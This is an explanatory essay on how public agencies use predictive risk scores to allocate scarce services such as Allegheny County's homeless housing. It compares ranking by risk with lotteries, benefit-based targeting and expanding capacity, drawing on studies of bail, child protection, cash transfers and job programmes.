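# Predictive accuracy and randomisation in the allocation of scarce public services

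## How risk scores decide who receives scarce help

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to suffer a particular bad outcome, such as homelessness, if nobody helps. Public agencies use these scores when a service has fewer places than people who qualify. They score every applicant and give all the places to the people with the highest scores. This rule is ranking by risk, also called need-based targeting, risk-based targeting or top-k selection, where k is the number of places. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of scores in hospitals, schools, courts, job centres and homelessness services.

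Critics of the practice have complained that its predictions are biased or inaccurate. Some also argue that even if the predictions were good, accuracy would be one goal among several, and agencies should leave some of these decisions partly to chance.

### Building a score

In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues discuss cases like that of a public employment office with too few training places. Such an office might first pick an outcome that its own records can show, such as being out of work a year later. It then trains a model on the files of past jobseekers, whose outcomes it already knows. The model is a formula that turns what the office knew about a person at the start (age, schooling, earlier jobs) into a probability of that outcome. The office applies the formula to each new applicant, sorts the applicants by the result, and works down the list until the places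 run out.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has published an unusual amount about how it uses risk scores to decide who receives scarce help. Briem (2026), in *Data Brief*, reports that the county had a population of 1,225,035 in July 2025. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services covers child welfare, behavioural health care, homelessness and housing, and support for older people and people with disabilities. It serves more than 200,000 residents a year through over 300 community organisations, according to its *Learn About DHS*. It receives about $1 billion a year, more than half of which goes to behavioural health, according to its *DHS Budget and Funding*.

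The Allegheny County Department of Human Services never has enough long-term housing for homeless people. Permanent supportive housing combines a subsidised home with support services, while rapid rehousing pays toward rent for a limited time. In January 2025 the county had 1,167 permanent supportive housing beds and 497 rapid rehousing beds, but few come free because tenants stay for a long time. The department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) reports that about 800 units, including temporary "bridge" housing, became vacant in 2019. More than 2,000 eligible households were assessed that year, leaving a gap of about 1,200 units.

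To receive federal money, local homelessness systems must use an assessment tool that puts the most vulnerable people first (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*). Until 2020, Allegheny County used the VI-SPDAT, a widely used questionnaire that asked people in the middle of a housing crisis about self-harm, drug use and sexual risk-taking, and relied on them to remember accurately and answer honestly. A 2018 county analysis found that the answers did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. In August 2020, the county replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a score based on records it already holds.

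The current version, which dates from August 2025, estimates the chance of four events in the twelve months after an assessment: a mental health inpatient stay, four or more emergency room visits, a jail booking, and any use of a shelter or contact with street outreach workers. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), staff trained a separate model for each event, using 18,008 past assessments for jail and homelessness and 13,673 for the two health events. The county can observe the health events only for people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about a person's record. Staff began with almost 800 possible inputs, including past shelter stays, criminal charges,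 diagnoses and child welfare referrals.

Each model places the applicant on a scale from 1 to 20, and a table converts the four positions into points. The top position earns 15 points for homelessness and 5 for each of the other three events (jail, emergency visits and inpatient care). A position between 5 and 9 earns 3 points for homelessness and 1 for each of the others. The total is then converted into a final score from 1 to 10. An applicant at the top for homelessness and between 5 and 9 for everything else gets 18 points. So does an applicant at the top for the other three events and between 5 and 9 for homelessness. They rank equally because the department decided that homelessness should carry half the weight, a choice that data could not have settled.

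The choice of outcomes to predict matters as much as the weights given to them. Before 2025 the score left out homelessness, and it predicted homelessness barely better than chance. Adding it changed who ranked highest. Among single applicants with a score of 10, the share of women fell from 30 to 23 per cent, probably because men in this population face a higher risk of homelessness over the following year (38 per cent, against 26 for women). The department has also built a model that estimates, when someone enters a shelter, how likely they are to stay for a very long time. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that more than 40 per cent of people in the model's highest-risk group go on to extended homelessness, over three times the usual rate. Ranking people by that estimate would produce a different list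 again.

Once a score is in use, people with high scores get housing, which may prevent the events the model is supposed to predict. A model trained on their later records could learn to associate a high-risk history with good outcomes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services therefore trained its models only on people who did not receive housing. Because that sample differs from the people who do, staff gave extra weight to those in the sample who closely resembled people who received housing. The component models estimate what the department calls "risk of outcome if not assigned to housing".

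### From score to placement

A person who needs housing contacts the Allegheny Link, the county's intake service, where a worker generates the score. If the county's records on the person go back less than 90 days, or the person has just moved to the area or is fleeing domestic violence, the worker also asks a short set of questions. The answers produce a second score on the same scale, and the worker uses the higher one. The worker then checks which programmes the person qualifies for, and the person joins their waiting lists. Each vacancy goes to the individual or family with the highest score on that programme's list.

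A member of staff makes the final decision, and staff can discuss cases where the score seems inconsistent with what the applicant has told them. But Cheng and colleagues point out that strict eligibility rules limit how far staff can move anyone on a waiting list, so they have considerably less discretion than judges setting bail. A referral also does not guarantee a home. Some applicants turn the offer down, some are in hospital or jail when it comes, and some have dropped off the list because staff could not reach them.

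### Precision, recall and a worked example

Precision and recall measure how well a score picks people out at a given cutoff. Precision is the share of the selected people who would suffer the outcome without help. Recall is the share of all such people whom the selection includes. The figures below, for applicants with a score of 10, come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a web page that the department has since updated.

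| Event within twelve months | Rate among everyone assessed | Precision at score 10 | Recall at score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 12% | 29% | 26% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 46% | 21% |
| Jail booking | 16% | 39% | 22% |
| Shelter use or street outreach | 32% | 58% | 16% |

People who score 10 are roughly twice as likely as the average applicant to suffer each event, yet they account for only 16 per cent of those who will be homeless in the following year. This is partly because the group is small. About a tenth of applicants score 10, while nearly a third of all applicants will be homeless at some point in the year, so even a perfect forecast could fit less than a third of them into a group that size. Low recall can therefore be due to a shortage of places as much as to a weak model.

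An invented case allows an exact comparison between ranking and chance. One hundred people apply for 30 places. Thirty of them have a risk of 0.8, another thirty a risk of 0.5, and the remaining forty a risk of 0.2. Suppose these scores are correct. If nobody received help, the expected number of bad outcomes would be

30 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.2 = 24 + 15 + 8 = 47.

Ranking by risk gives every place to the people at 0.8. It reaches 24 of the 47 people who would suffer the outcome, a recall of 51 per cent, and its precision is 80 per cent. If the agency holds an equal lottery instead, each applicant has a 0.3 chance of a place, so the winners will include, on average, 9 people at 0.8, 9 at 0.5 and 12 at 0.2. Of these, an average of 7.2 + 4.5 + 2.4 = 14.1 would have suffered the outcome, about ten fewer than ranking by risk reaches. Recall falls to 30 per cent and precision to 47 per cent.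 An agency with perfect foresight would fill all 30 places with people headed for a bad outcome and reach 64 per cent of them, so ranking by risk also falls well short of the ideal.

### What a score leaves out

A service can reach someone who is headed for a bad outcome without preventing it. To define the service's effect, statisticians use two potential outcomes for each person. Y(0) is the outcome without the service, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. For a bad event, each equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Someone who would return to the street without housing, but not with it, has a treatment effect of −1. Someone who would return in both cases, or in neither, has an effect of 0. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because the person either receives the service or does not. Liu and colleagues refer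 to this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

A risk score estimates Y(0), averaged over people with similar records, and does not take Y(1) into account. This is one reason agencies can build scores so readily. Wilder and Welle (2025) note in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* that existing historical data are often enough to estimate what happens without treatment. But ranking by risk therefore "only considers one half of the story", as Liu and colleagues put it. In the invented case, the scores of 0.8 would be equally accurate whether the service prevented all 24 of the bad outcomes it reached or none of them.

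The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wants its housing to go to people who are "at highest need and would benefit from it the most". The score measures only need, so other evidence has to link it to benefit. The department added homelessness to the score because of evidence that supportive housing and rapid rehousing effectively eliminate the risk of future homelessness. If that holds for everyone, then Y(1) is 0 for every person housed, which means that housing removes each person's entire risk and the people at highest risk have the most to gain. But the evidence the department cites is about homelessness, not the jail stays, emergency room visits and inpatient stays that make up the other half of the score.

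An agency deciding whether to expand or close a programme usually wants to know the average treatment effect, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. This is the rate of bad outcomes if everyone received the service, minus the rate if nobody did. Ranking by risk makes this effect hard to estimate. Suppose the service in the invented case cuts each person's risk by a quarter, so serving all 100 applicants would lower the rate from 47 per cent to about 35. Under ranking by risk, the risk for the 30 people served falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so 18 of them, or 60 per cent, are still expected to have the bad outcome. Among the 70 people turned away, the expected number is 23, or 33 per cent. An evaluator who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that the service does harm.

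A randomised controlled trial avoids this mistake by assigning the service by chance, so that recipients and non-recipients start, on average, with the same mix of risks. In the invented case, the expected rates would be about 35 per cent with the service and 47 per cent without it, an average treatment effect of 12 percentage points. With only 100 people, chance variation could easily hide an effect of that size, so a real trial would need many more.

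The equal lottery, which did badly at reaching people in need, would therefore be a good way to test whether the service works. Wilder and Welle (Welle works for the Allegheny department) propose that agencies randomise to learn this, giving people in greater need a better chance of a place but leaving nobody certain of being served or refused. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that agencies should randomise to be fair, because everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of receiving it.

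## The case for giving help to those at highest predicted risk

In the invented case of 100 applicants for 30 places, an equal lottery gives about 12 places to people with a risk of 0.2 and turns away about 21 of the 30 people with a risk of 0.8. Supporters of ranking by risk think this is a bad way to use scarce help. They argue that an agency with good evidence about who is likely to become homeless should help those people first, and that drawing lots ignores that evidence. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli also defends allocating scarce goods directly instead of by lottery.

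### Priority for the worst off

The moral argument is that help matters more when the recipient is badly off. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful disability. Nagel could move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit assigns numbers to the outcomes, with each unit representing roughly the same benefit to either child. The healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in the city, compared with 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, though he allows that other considerations could outweigh this.

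Moving to the city gives the disabled child one unit and takes five from the healthy child. A parent who prefers the city on these grounds must think that a unit for the disabled child matters more than five times as much as a unit for the healthy child. A parent who thinks it matters three times as much should choose the suburb. People can give more or less priority to the worst off, and the size of the benefit still matters.

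As Rendall explains, supporters of this view want to help people because their absolute position is bad, whether or not anyone else is better off. This distinguishes the view from a belief in equality. Someone facing a winter on the street has a strong claim to a housing agency's help because of how bad that winter would be.

A risk score is a forecast, so it does not directly measure how badly off someone is now. But people who are likely to become homeless, or to end up in hospital or jail, are usually in a bad position already. A more serious difficulty is that giving priority to the worst off means giving extra weight to the benefits they receive, which is no reason to offer them a service that does not help them. Supporters of ranking by risk therefore also need a reason to think the service helps the people at the top of the list.

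### When a forecast is enough

Sometimes an agency already knows what its help does and only needs to know who will need it. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work on a cloudy day only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella will not affect the weather.

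They express the difference in an equation. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, meaning how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision. It depends on Y, just as an umbrella is worth more if it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction. The term in brackets is the value of changing the outcome, and calculating it requires knowing how the decision affects the outcome. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so the term in brackets is zero and a better forecast leads directly to a better decision.

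Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it does little good for a patient who dies within the year. They took 98,090 patients who had one of these operations in 2010, trained a model on the earlier insurance claims of two-thirds of them, and tested it on the rest. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2 per cent of patients died overall, compared with 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

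Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that giving the riskiest tenth of patients' operations to lower-risk patients instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations across Medicare and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived. The researchers looked for signs that the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, such as more visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference.

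Most scarce public services are meant to change the outcome being predicted, which an umbrella does not do. Kleinberg and colleagues still list identifying the highest-risk young people, so that programmes can target them, as an example of a prediction problem. This makes sense if the agency already knows how the service affects people who would otherwise suffer the outcome, as Allegheny County assumes it does for housing and homelessness. Without that knowledge, a high risk could be a reason to provide the service or to withhold it. In the surgery example, a high risk of death is a reason to refuse the operation.

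### More room for improvement

One reason to expect larger benefits at the top of the list is that a service cannot prevent more harm than would have happened without it. Even a perfect service can lower a risk of 0.2 by only 0.2, which is the same reduction as cutting a risk of 0.8 by a quarter. If the service in the invented case cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, ranking by risk prevents six bad outcomes on average, compared with about three and a half under an equal lottery.

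Targeting help by predicted risk matters most for rare events. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model on Chicago police records covering almost 644,000 people. They predicted who would be shot rather than who would be arrested for a shooting, because arrests partly depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17 per cent became shooting victims within 18 months, compared with 0.9 per cent of everyone whose risk was predicted.

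Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a gunshot injury at $2.3 million. If a programme could halve the risk for those 500 people, it would be worth paying up to $190,900 per person. For someone with the average risk of 0.9 per cent, halving the risk would be worth only about $10,000. Intensive support from trained staff might easily cost more than that.

High-risk groups also make a programme easier to test. Heller and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 680 people from the top 1 per cent of predicted risk to have a good chance of detecting a halving of their risk. It would need 1,092 people from the next 1 per cent. This is a good reason to identify people at high risk, but an agency could still draw lots among them.

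The halving is an assumption, and Heller and colleagues say there is little research on which social programmes reduce shootings in this population. One programme they discuss, READI Chicago, served men at high risk of gun violence and took referrals from a closely related model and from outreach workers. The men outreach workers referred responded better than those the model picked. But among the outreach workers' referrals, the fall in serious violence came from men whom the model also rated as high-risk, so the two methods worked best together.

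The top 500 also made up only 2 per cent of Chicago's shooting victims over the period. A longer list of the 4,244 people at highest risk included almost no women.

### Existing records and consistent decisions

Agencies can also start using risk scores without first running an experiment. Sharma and Wilder point out in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) that an agency may lack the time or money for a randomised trial, or may think it wrong to withhold help to gather evidence. It still has places to fill, and it can rank applicants using the records it already holds.

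Using risk as a stand-in for benefit is reasonable if people at higher risk tend to benefit more. Sharma and Wilder studied five trials and found that, in most of them, people at higher risk did benefit more on average, though benefit also varied a great deal in ways that risk did not explain.

Supporters also value consistency. Two applicants with the same records get the same score, whichever member of staff they meet and however well they describe their problems. Without a score, agencies have to choose in some other way. Liu and colleagues discuss research by Johnson and Zhang on housing vouchers, in which the priority categories reflected a loose mix of aims, including traditional ideas about the "deserving poor", local ties and health needs. Heller and colleagues note that outreach staff in Chicago violence prevention know things that police records leave out, but can miss people outside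 their networks, and that their organisations have an incentive to serve people who are easy to find.

Experts who rank cases by judgement can make large mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) describes earlier research on judges in New York City, who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The judges jailed about 10 per cent of defendants whose predicted risk of missing court or reoffending was close to zero, yet released nearly half of some groups whose predicted risk was as high as four in five.

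Consistency is a weaker reason to rank people by predicted risk near the cutoff. The last person to get a place and the first to miss out may have almost the same score, and a small error in either person's records could change which of them gets help.

### What better ranking is worth

Ludwig and colleagues try to put a value on correcting such mistakes. They use the marginal value of public funds, which divides a policy's benefit to the people it affects by its net cost to the government:

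MVPF = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC).

Here ΔW is what those people would be willing to pay for the policy's effects, ΔE is what the government spends up front, and ΔC is what it saves as a result. Suppose a programme costs $2 million, saves the government $1 million and gives people benefits worth $3 million. Its value is 3, meaning three dollars of benefit for each dollar of net cost. If the government saves more than it spends and people still benefit, economists call the value infinite, even if the benefits are small. For example, a policy that saved the government one dollar more than it cost and gave people one dollar of benefit would have an infinite value.

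In a simulation of New York's bail decisions, an algorithm reduced pretrial detention by up to 40 per cent without increasing crime or missed court dates. Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges using the algorithm as an aid would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or about 1,000 fewer detentions a year. Each avoided jail spell is worth about $3,200 to the defendant and saves the government about $34,500, so 1,000 fewer detentions would save the government about $34.5 million a year. They estimate that the algorithm cost about $4 million to build and introduce, so preventing 116 detentions in a year would cover that cost.

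They also find infinite values for algorithms that choose patients for heart tests, workplaces for safety inspections, and students for remedial college courses. The inspection example supports ranking by risk most directly. Sending inspectors to the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would prevent an estimated 15,934 serious injuries. Sending them where the estimated *effect* of an inspection is largest would prevent an estimated 16,524, only about 4 per cent more.

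The word "infinite" may make these figures sound more certain than they are. The estimate for college courses comes from a randomised trial, but for bail and heart tests Ludwig and colleagues had to assume how judges and doctors would respond. In most of their examples the alternative is human judgement, so the results provide little evidence on how ranking by risk compares with a lottery.

Ludwig and colleagues also chose their examples, and they say it would be premature to claim that algorithms do better than other policies on average. They want more pilots and careful evaluations before governments expand their use of these tools. Berk Özler, an economist, adds in the World Bank's *Should we evaluate more algorithms?* that consulting staff and testing a tool in practice can cost more than building the algorithm. Estimates of an algorithm's net benefit should include these costs.

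### Trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a risk score in a large Colorado county. Teams of social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30 per cent. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of entering foster care within two years. For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomised which households' scores the teams could see. The study covered 4,681 children, and the teams always made the final decision.

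The latest version of the study, from February 2026, reports that children whose scores the teams could see had 21 per cent fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. The p-value was 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index.

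The teams did not get these results by ranking children by risk. They investigated no more children overall, and investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. But they chose differently among the reports, and investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent without the scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which left the teams more time to consider the new allegation. Some high-scoring children may also have had little to gain from another visit, since 30 per cent of those with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year.

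Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured this rule, it did no better than the teams who could see the scores. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out without the scores. The trial is therefore better evidence for showing risk scores to experienced staff than for using the scores alone to decide whom to investigate.

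A newer trial comes closer to ranking by risk. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew. But supervisors still made the decisions, and some of the fall in reports may have come from the extra foster placements, since those children were no longer living at home.

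## The case for aiming at benefit or capacity instead of risk

Ranking by risk does the most good when the people at highest risk are also those the service helps most. Some researchers who have tested whether this is true think agencies should rank people by expected benefit instead. Others think agencies put too much effort into ranking people and too little into creating places, and neither argument depends on holding a lottery.

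### Whether people at high risk benefit most

Sharma and Wilder compared the two ways of ranking people, using data from five randomised controlled trials. One gave large one-off capital grants to very poor families in India. Another, the National Supported Work Demonstration, offered job training in the United States. Two medical trials tested a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery and acupuncture for chronic headaches. The fifth, Tennessee's STAR project, placed some kindergarten pupils in classes of 13 to 17 and others in classes of 22 to 25.

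Sharma and Wilder estimated risk with a model trained on the people in each trial who did not receive the treatment. To estimate benefit, they began with a model's prediction of each person's outcome and corrected it using what actually happened. For someone who received the treatment, the corrected estimate of the outcome with treatment is

prediction + (actual outcome − prediction) ÷ assignment probability.

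The assignment probability is the chance that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. The estimate for someone who did not receive it is just the prediction.

Suppose a trial gives a woman an even chance of a place in job training. A model predicts that she would earn $10,000 a year after training, but she would actually earn $12,000. If she gets a place, the estimate is 10,000 + 2,000 ÷ 0.5 = $14,000. If she does not, it stays at $10,000. These two estimates average $12,000, so over many people the errors tend to cancel out. The same procedure estimates her earnings without training, and subtracting that from the estimate with training gives the estimated benefit.

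The tendency for people at higher risk to benefit more was weak. It did not appear in the job-training trial, and the estimates in the other trials were very uncertain. Ranking by risk tended to do better than an equal lottery, but the confidence intervals (the ranges of values consistent with the data) overlapped in all five trials.

Ranking by predicted benefit was not much better, and clearly beat ranking by risk only in the Tennessee class-size trial. Sharma and Wilder conclude that most of the trials had too few people, or recorded too little about them, for a model to learn who benefits.

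To see what an agency might gain from better information, Sharma and Wilder ran a simulation that ranked people by their corrected estimates, which include each person's actual outcome. No agency could do this, because it would need to know the outcomes before choosing whom to help. Ranking by benefit did significantly better than ranking by risk in all five trials. It usually still did better after they biased the data by removing the treated people who seemed to have gained most and the untreated people who seemed to have least to gain. In most cases, ranking by risk did better only if the agency gave at least four and a half times as much weight to someone at the 75th percentile of risk as to someone at the 25th.

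The simulation may exaggerate the advantage. A corrected estimate for one person can be far off, as the $14,000 figure shows, and Sharma and Wilder measure success with the same kind of estimate. A ranking that picks people whose estimates happen to be high could therefore look successful even if everyone benefited equally. When Sharma and Wilder used only the information an agency would have, again biased the data, and counted everyone's gains equally, ranking by risk did at least as well as ranking by estimated benefit in the India and sore-throat trials.

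Sharma and Wilder also assume that an agency cares only about outcomes. If it believes it owes help to vulnerable people whatever the results, ranking by vulnerability may suit it better.

The shortage of data may be less serious than it looks. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) shows that an agency can choose well without knowing exactly how much each group gains. With M groups and a permitted error of ε, estimating every group's gain precisely requires a number of trial participants that grows with M/ε². A nearly ideal allocation requires a number that grows only with M/ε, provided that treatment effects follow what Casacuberta and Hardt call natural distributions. If ε is 0.1, that is 10 people per group instead of 100, ignoring constants. In data from real trials, their method also found nearly ideal allocations with surprisingly few participants.

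### Cash in Kenya and job programmes in Sweden

Larger trials can show more clearly who benefits. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied a charity's cash transfers to poor households in rural Kenya, using data on 4,749 eligible households. They predicted how much each household would consume without a transfer, which corresponds to a risk score, and how much a transfer would raise its consumption. Both predictions used the kind of basic household information a real programme would have.

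They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. Without a transfer, the poorest half consumed 45 per cent less per person than the half predicted to gain most. But the effect of a transfer on consumption was 64 per cent larger in the half predicted to gain most. Household size explained much of the difference, since larger households were less poor without a transfer and also gained more from one. Households headed by middle-aged adults were more likely to be among those that gained most, and those headed by young or old people among the poorest.

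Haushofer and colleagues also asked which households an agency should choose if it gave extra weight to gains for poorer people. They found that, over a conventional range of weights, the agency would choose at least as many of the households that gained most as of the poorest households. When they published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, they concluded that choosing households only by poverty was unattractive unless the agency's preferences were "extremely redistributive".

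The result depended on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, poorer households seemed to gain more, although Haushofer and colleagues think this was because every household received the same sum, which larger ones had to share among more people. They also warn that their results come from one programme in one place. If one programme serves the people who gain most from cash, the case for other programmes to focus on the poorest, and on whatever prevents them from benefiting, may be stronger.

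The Swedish Public Employment Service uses a model to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work, and recommends support programmes to people with the lowest chances. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) shows that this maximises welfare only if the programmes help people steadily less as their chance of finding work without help rises. Earlier studies tend to find larger effects for people at higher risk, but they compare broad groups, such as people above and below median risk, so they give little evidence about which of two people near the cutoff would benefit more.

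Caseworkers can override the model's recommendation, so they could pick people who would benefit more. Rambjer tested whether they do with records from 2022, using a booking system that assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. Among people whom caseworkers left to look for work on their own, the share who found it was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the model's recommendations. This suggests that caseworkers left out some people who needed a programme and gave places to others who could have managed without one. Their overrides also lowered employment overall, even though the model's recommendations aren't based on benefit.

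### More places or better predictions

Whichever quantity an agency predicts, it can spend money on improving the prediction or on helping more people. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these options using the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from a small increase in the number of places divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction.

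Perdomo assumes that the model predicts benefit itself and that benefits follow a bell curve. The average gain per member of the population is then

V = αμ + γσφ(z).

Here α is the share of people served, μ is the average benefit, and σ is the standard deviation of benefit across people. The model explains a share γ² of the variation in benefit. A share α of people lie above the cutoff z on a standard bell curve, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The first term is what an equal lottery would achieve, and the second is what prediction adds.

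A training programme might have 200 places for 10,000 unemployed people. If it gives people one extra month of work on average, with a standard deviation of two months, and the model explains 9 per cent of the variation, γ is 0.3. With 2 per cent of people served, φ(z) is 0.0484. The average gain across all 10,000 people is 0.02 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.0484 = 0.049 months, or about 490 months in total.

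| Method | Places | Variation explained | Months of work gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| Current model | 200 | 9% | 490 |
| Slightly better model (γ = 0.31) | 200 | 9.6% | 500 |
| Current model, more places | 300 | 9% | 710 |
| Perfect model | 200 | 100% | 1,170 |

Raising the share served by 0.01 adds about 220 months of work, while raising γ by 0.01 adds about 10, so the prediction-access ratio is about 22. Tripling the variation the model explains, from 9 to about 28 per cent, would achieve the same gain as the 100 extra places. The ratio tends to be larger when places are scarcer.

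An agency can't decide whether to add places from the ratio of 22 alone, because a change of 0.01 in one quantity may cost far more than the same change in the other. The 100 places are better value only if they cost less than about 22 times as much as the small improvement in the model. The table also shows that prediction can be very valuable. Even the weak model achieves more than twice as much as a lottery, and a perfect model with 200 places would achieve more than the current one with 300.

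Perdomo limits the result to services that help most people and to agencies that know their costs. He also finds that when the benefit is all-or-nothing, such as getting a job, adding places has an even larger advantage over improving prediction while places are scarce. Once there are about as many places as people who would benefit, better prediction becomes the priority.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies the ratio to agencies that aim only to reach the worst-off people. A shortage of places limits how many of those people the agencies can reach, even with a perfect forecast, as it does with Allegheny County's housing score.

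Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, replace the bell curves with real data. One of their examples uses a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that gives each recipient $100. Collecting the information needed to predict a household's poverty costs $13. They assume that the programme starts with information on 20 per cent of households and enough money to pay 5 per cent.

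If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a small increase in the number of recipients does much more good than a similar increase in the number of households surveyed. But adding a recipient costs about eight times as much as surveying a household, which almost exactly offsets the extra benefit, so the programme already has about the right balance between the two.

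The answer changes if the agency cares how poor each household is. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a standard formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. Under this formula, the programme should shift money from transfers to surveys, because finding the very poorest households matters more. The value of accuracy therefore depends on a moral judgement about how much priority to give the worst off.

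In a second example, which used German employment records, most of the gain from prediction came from information about jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency. Other kinds of information added little, so a simple rule based on that history might be enough.

Better predictions can also take time. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model an agency that learns more about people each month, while some of them suffer the outcome it wants to prevent. If one group has a 30 per cent risk of eviction each month and another has a 2 per cent risk, about 88 per cent of the first group will have been evicted after six months, compared with 11 per cent of the second. By then, most of the people who were easiest to identify as high-risk have already been evicted, and those who remain are harder to rank. When risks are very unequal,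 acting early on a rougher prediction can prevent more harm than waiting for a better one.

### Choosing schools instead of students

An agency may not need a score for each person. According to Liu and colleagues, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how likely middle-school students were to graduate from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined its predictions for about 215,000 students. Almost 97 per cent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk.

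It is much less clear that the system helped anyone graduate. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to compare students just inside the cutoff for the high-risk category with similar students just outside it. Those inside were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points. The estimate measures the effect of receiving the label, since the state did not require schools to provide any help. Liu and colleagues note that the state also kept no systematic record of what help schools gave.

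The scores could also have put students in the wrong order. Among students whose true chance of graduating was 80 per cent, the predicted chance was about 35 per cent for White students and about 60 per cent for non-White students. Although the predictions for non-White students were closer to the truth, a school that started with the lowest predicted chances would have helped White students before non-White students with the same risk.

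Perdomo and colleagues then considered choosing students using only information about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Among students in similar schools, test scores and other individual information did little to improve predictions of who would graduate. Predictions that used individual information were slightly more accurate, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by school and district would have raised graduation rates just as much. This assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. They also caution against applying the finding to places as different as New York City.

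Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) develop a general version of the argument in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. An agency can pay for predictions about individuals, or it can send its whole budget to the worst-off schools or neighbourhoods and let local staff leave out people who plainly do not need help. If predictions use 20 per cent of a budget that would otherwise pay for 1,000 places, the agency can fund only 800. Even if the agency allocates those 800 perfectly, the local approach does better if more than 800 of its 1,000 places go to people who benefit fully.

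How well an agency does by choosing schools instead of individual students depends on inequality between areas. When need is concentrated in a few schools, most students there will benefit, so the agency loses little by not ranking them. Choosing schools achieves little when they all have a similar mix of students. Shirali and colleagues find that individual prediction works better only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is large. They illustrate this with household incomes in selected school districts, assuming that prediction takes a fifth of the budget. Choosing districts worked better in greater Los Angeles and New York State, while choosing individuals worked better in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's.

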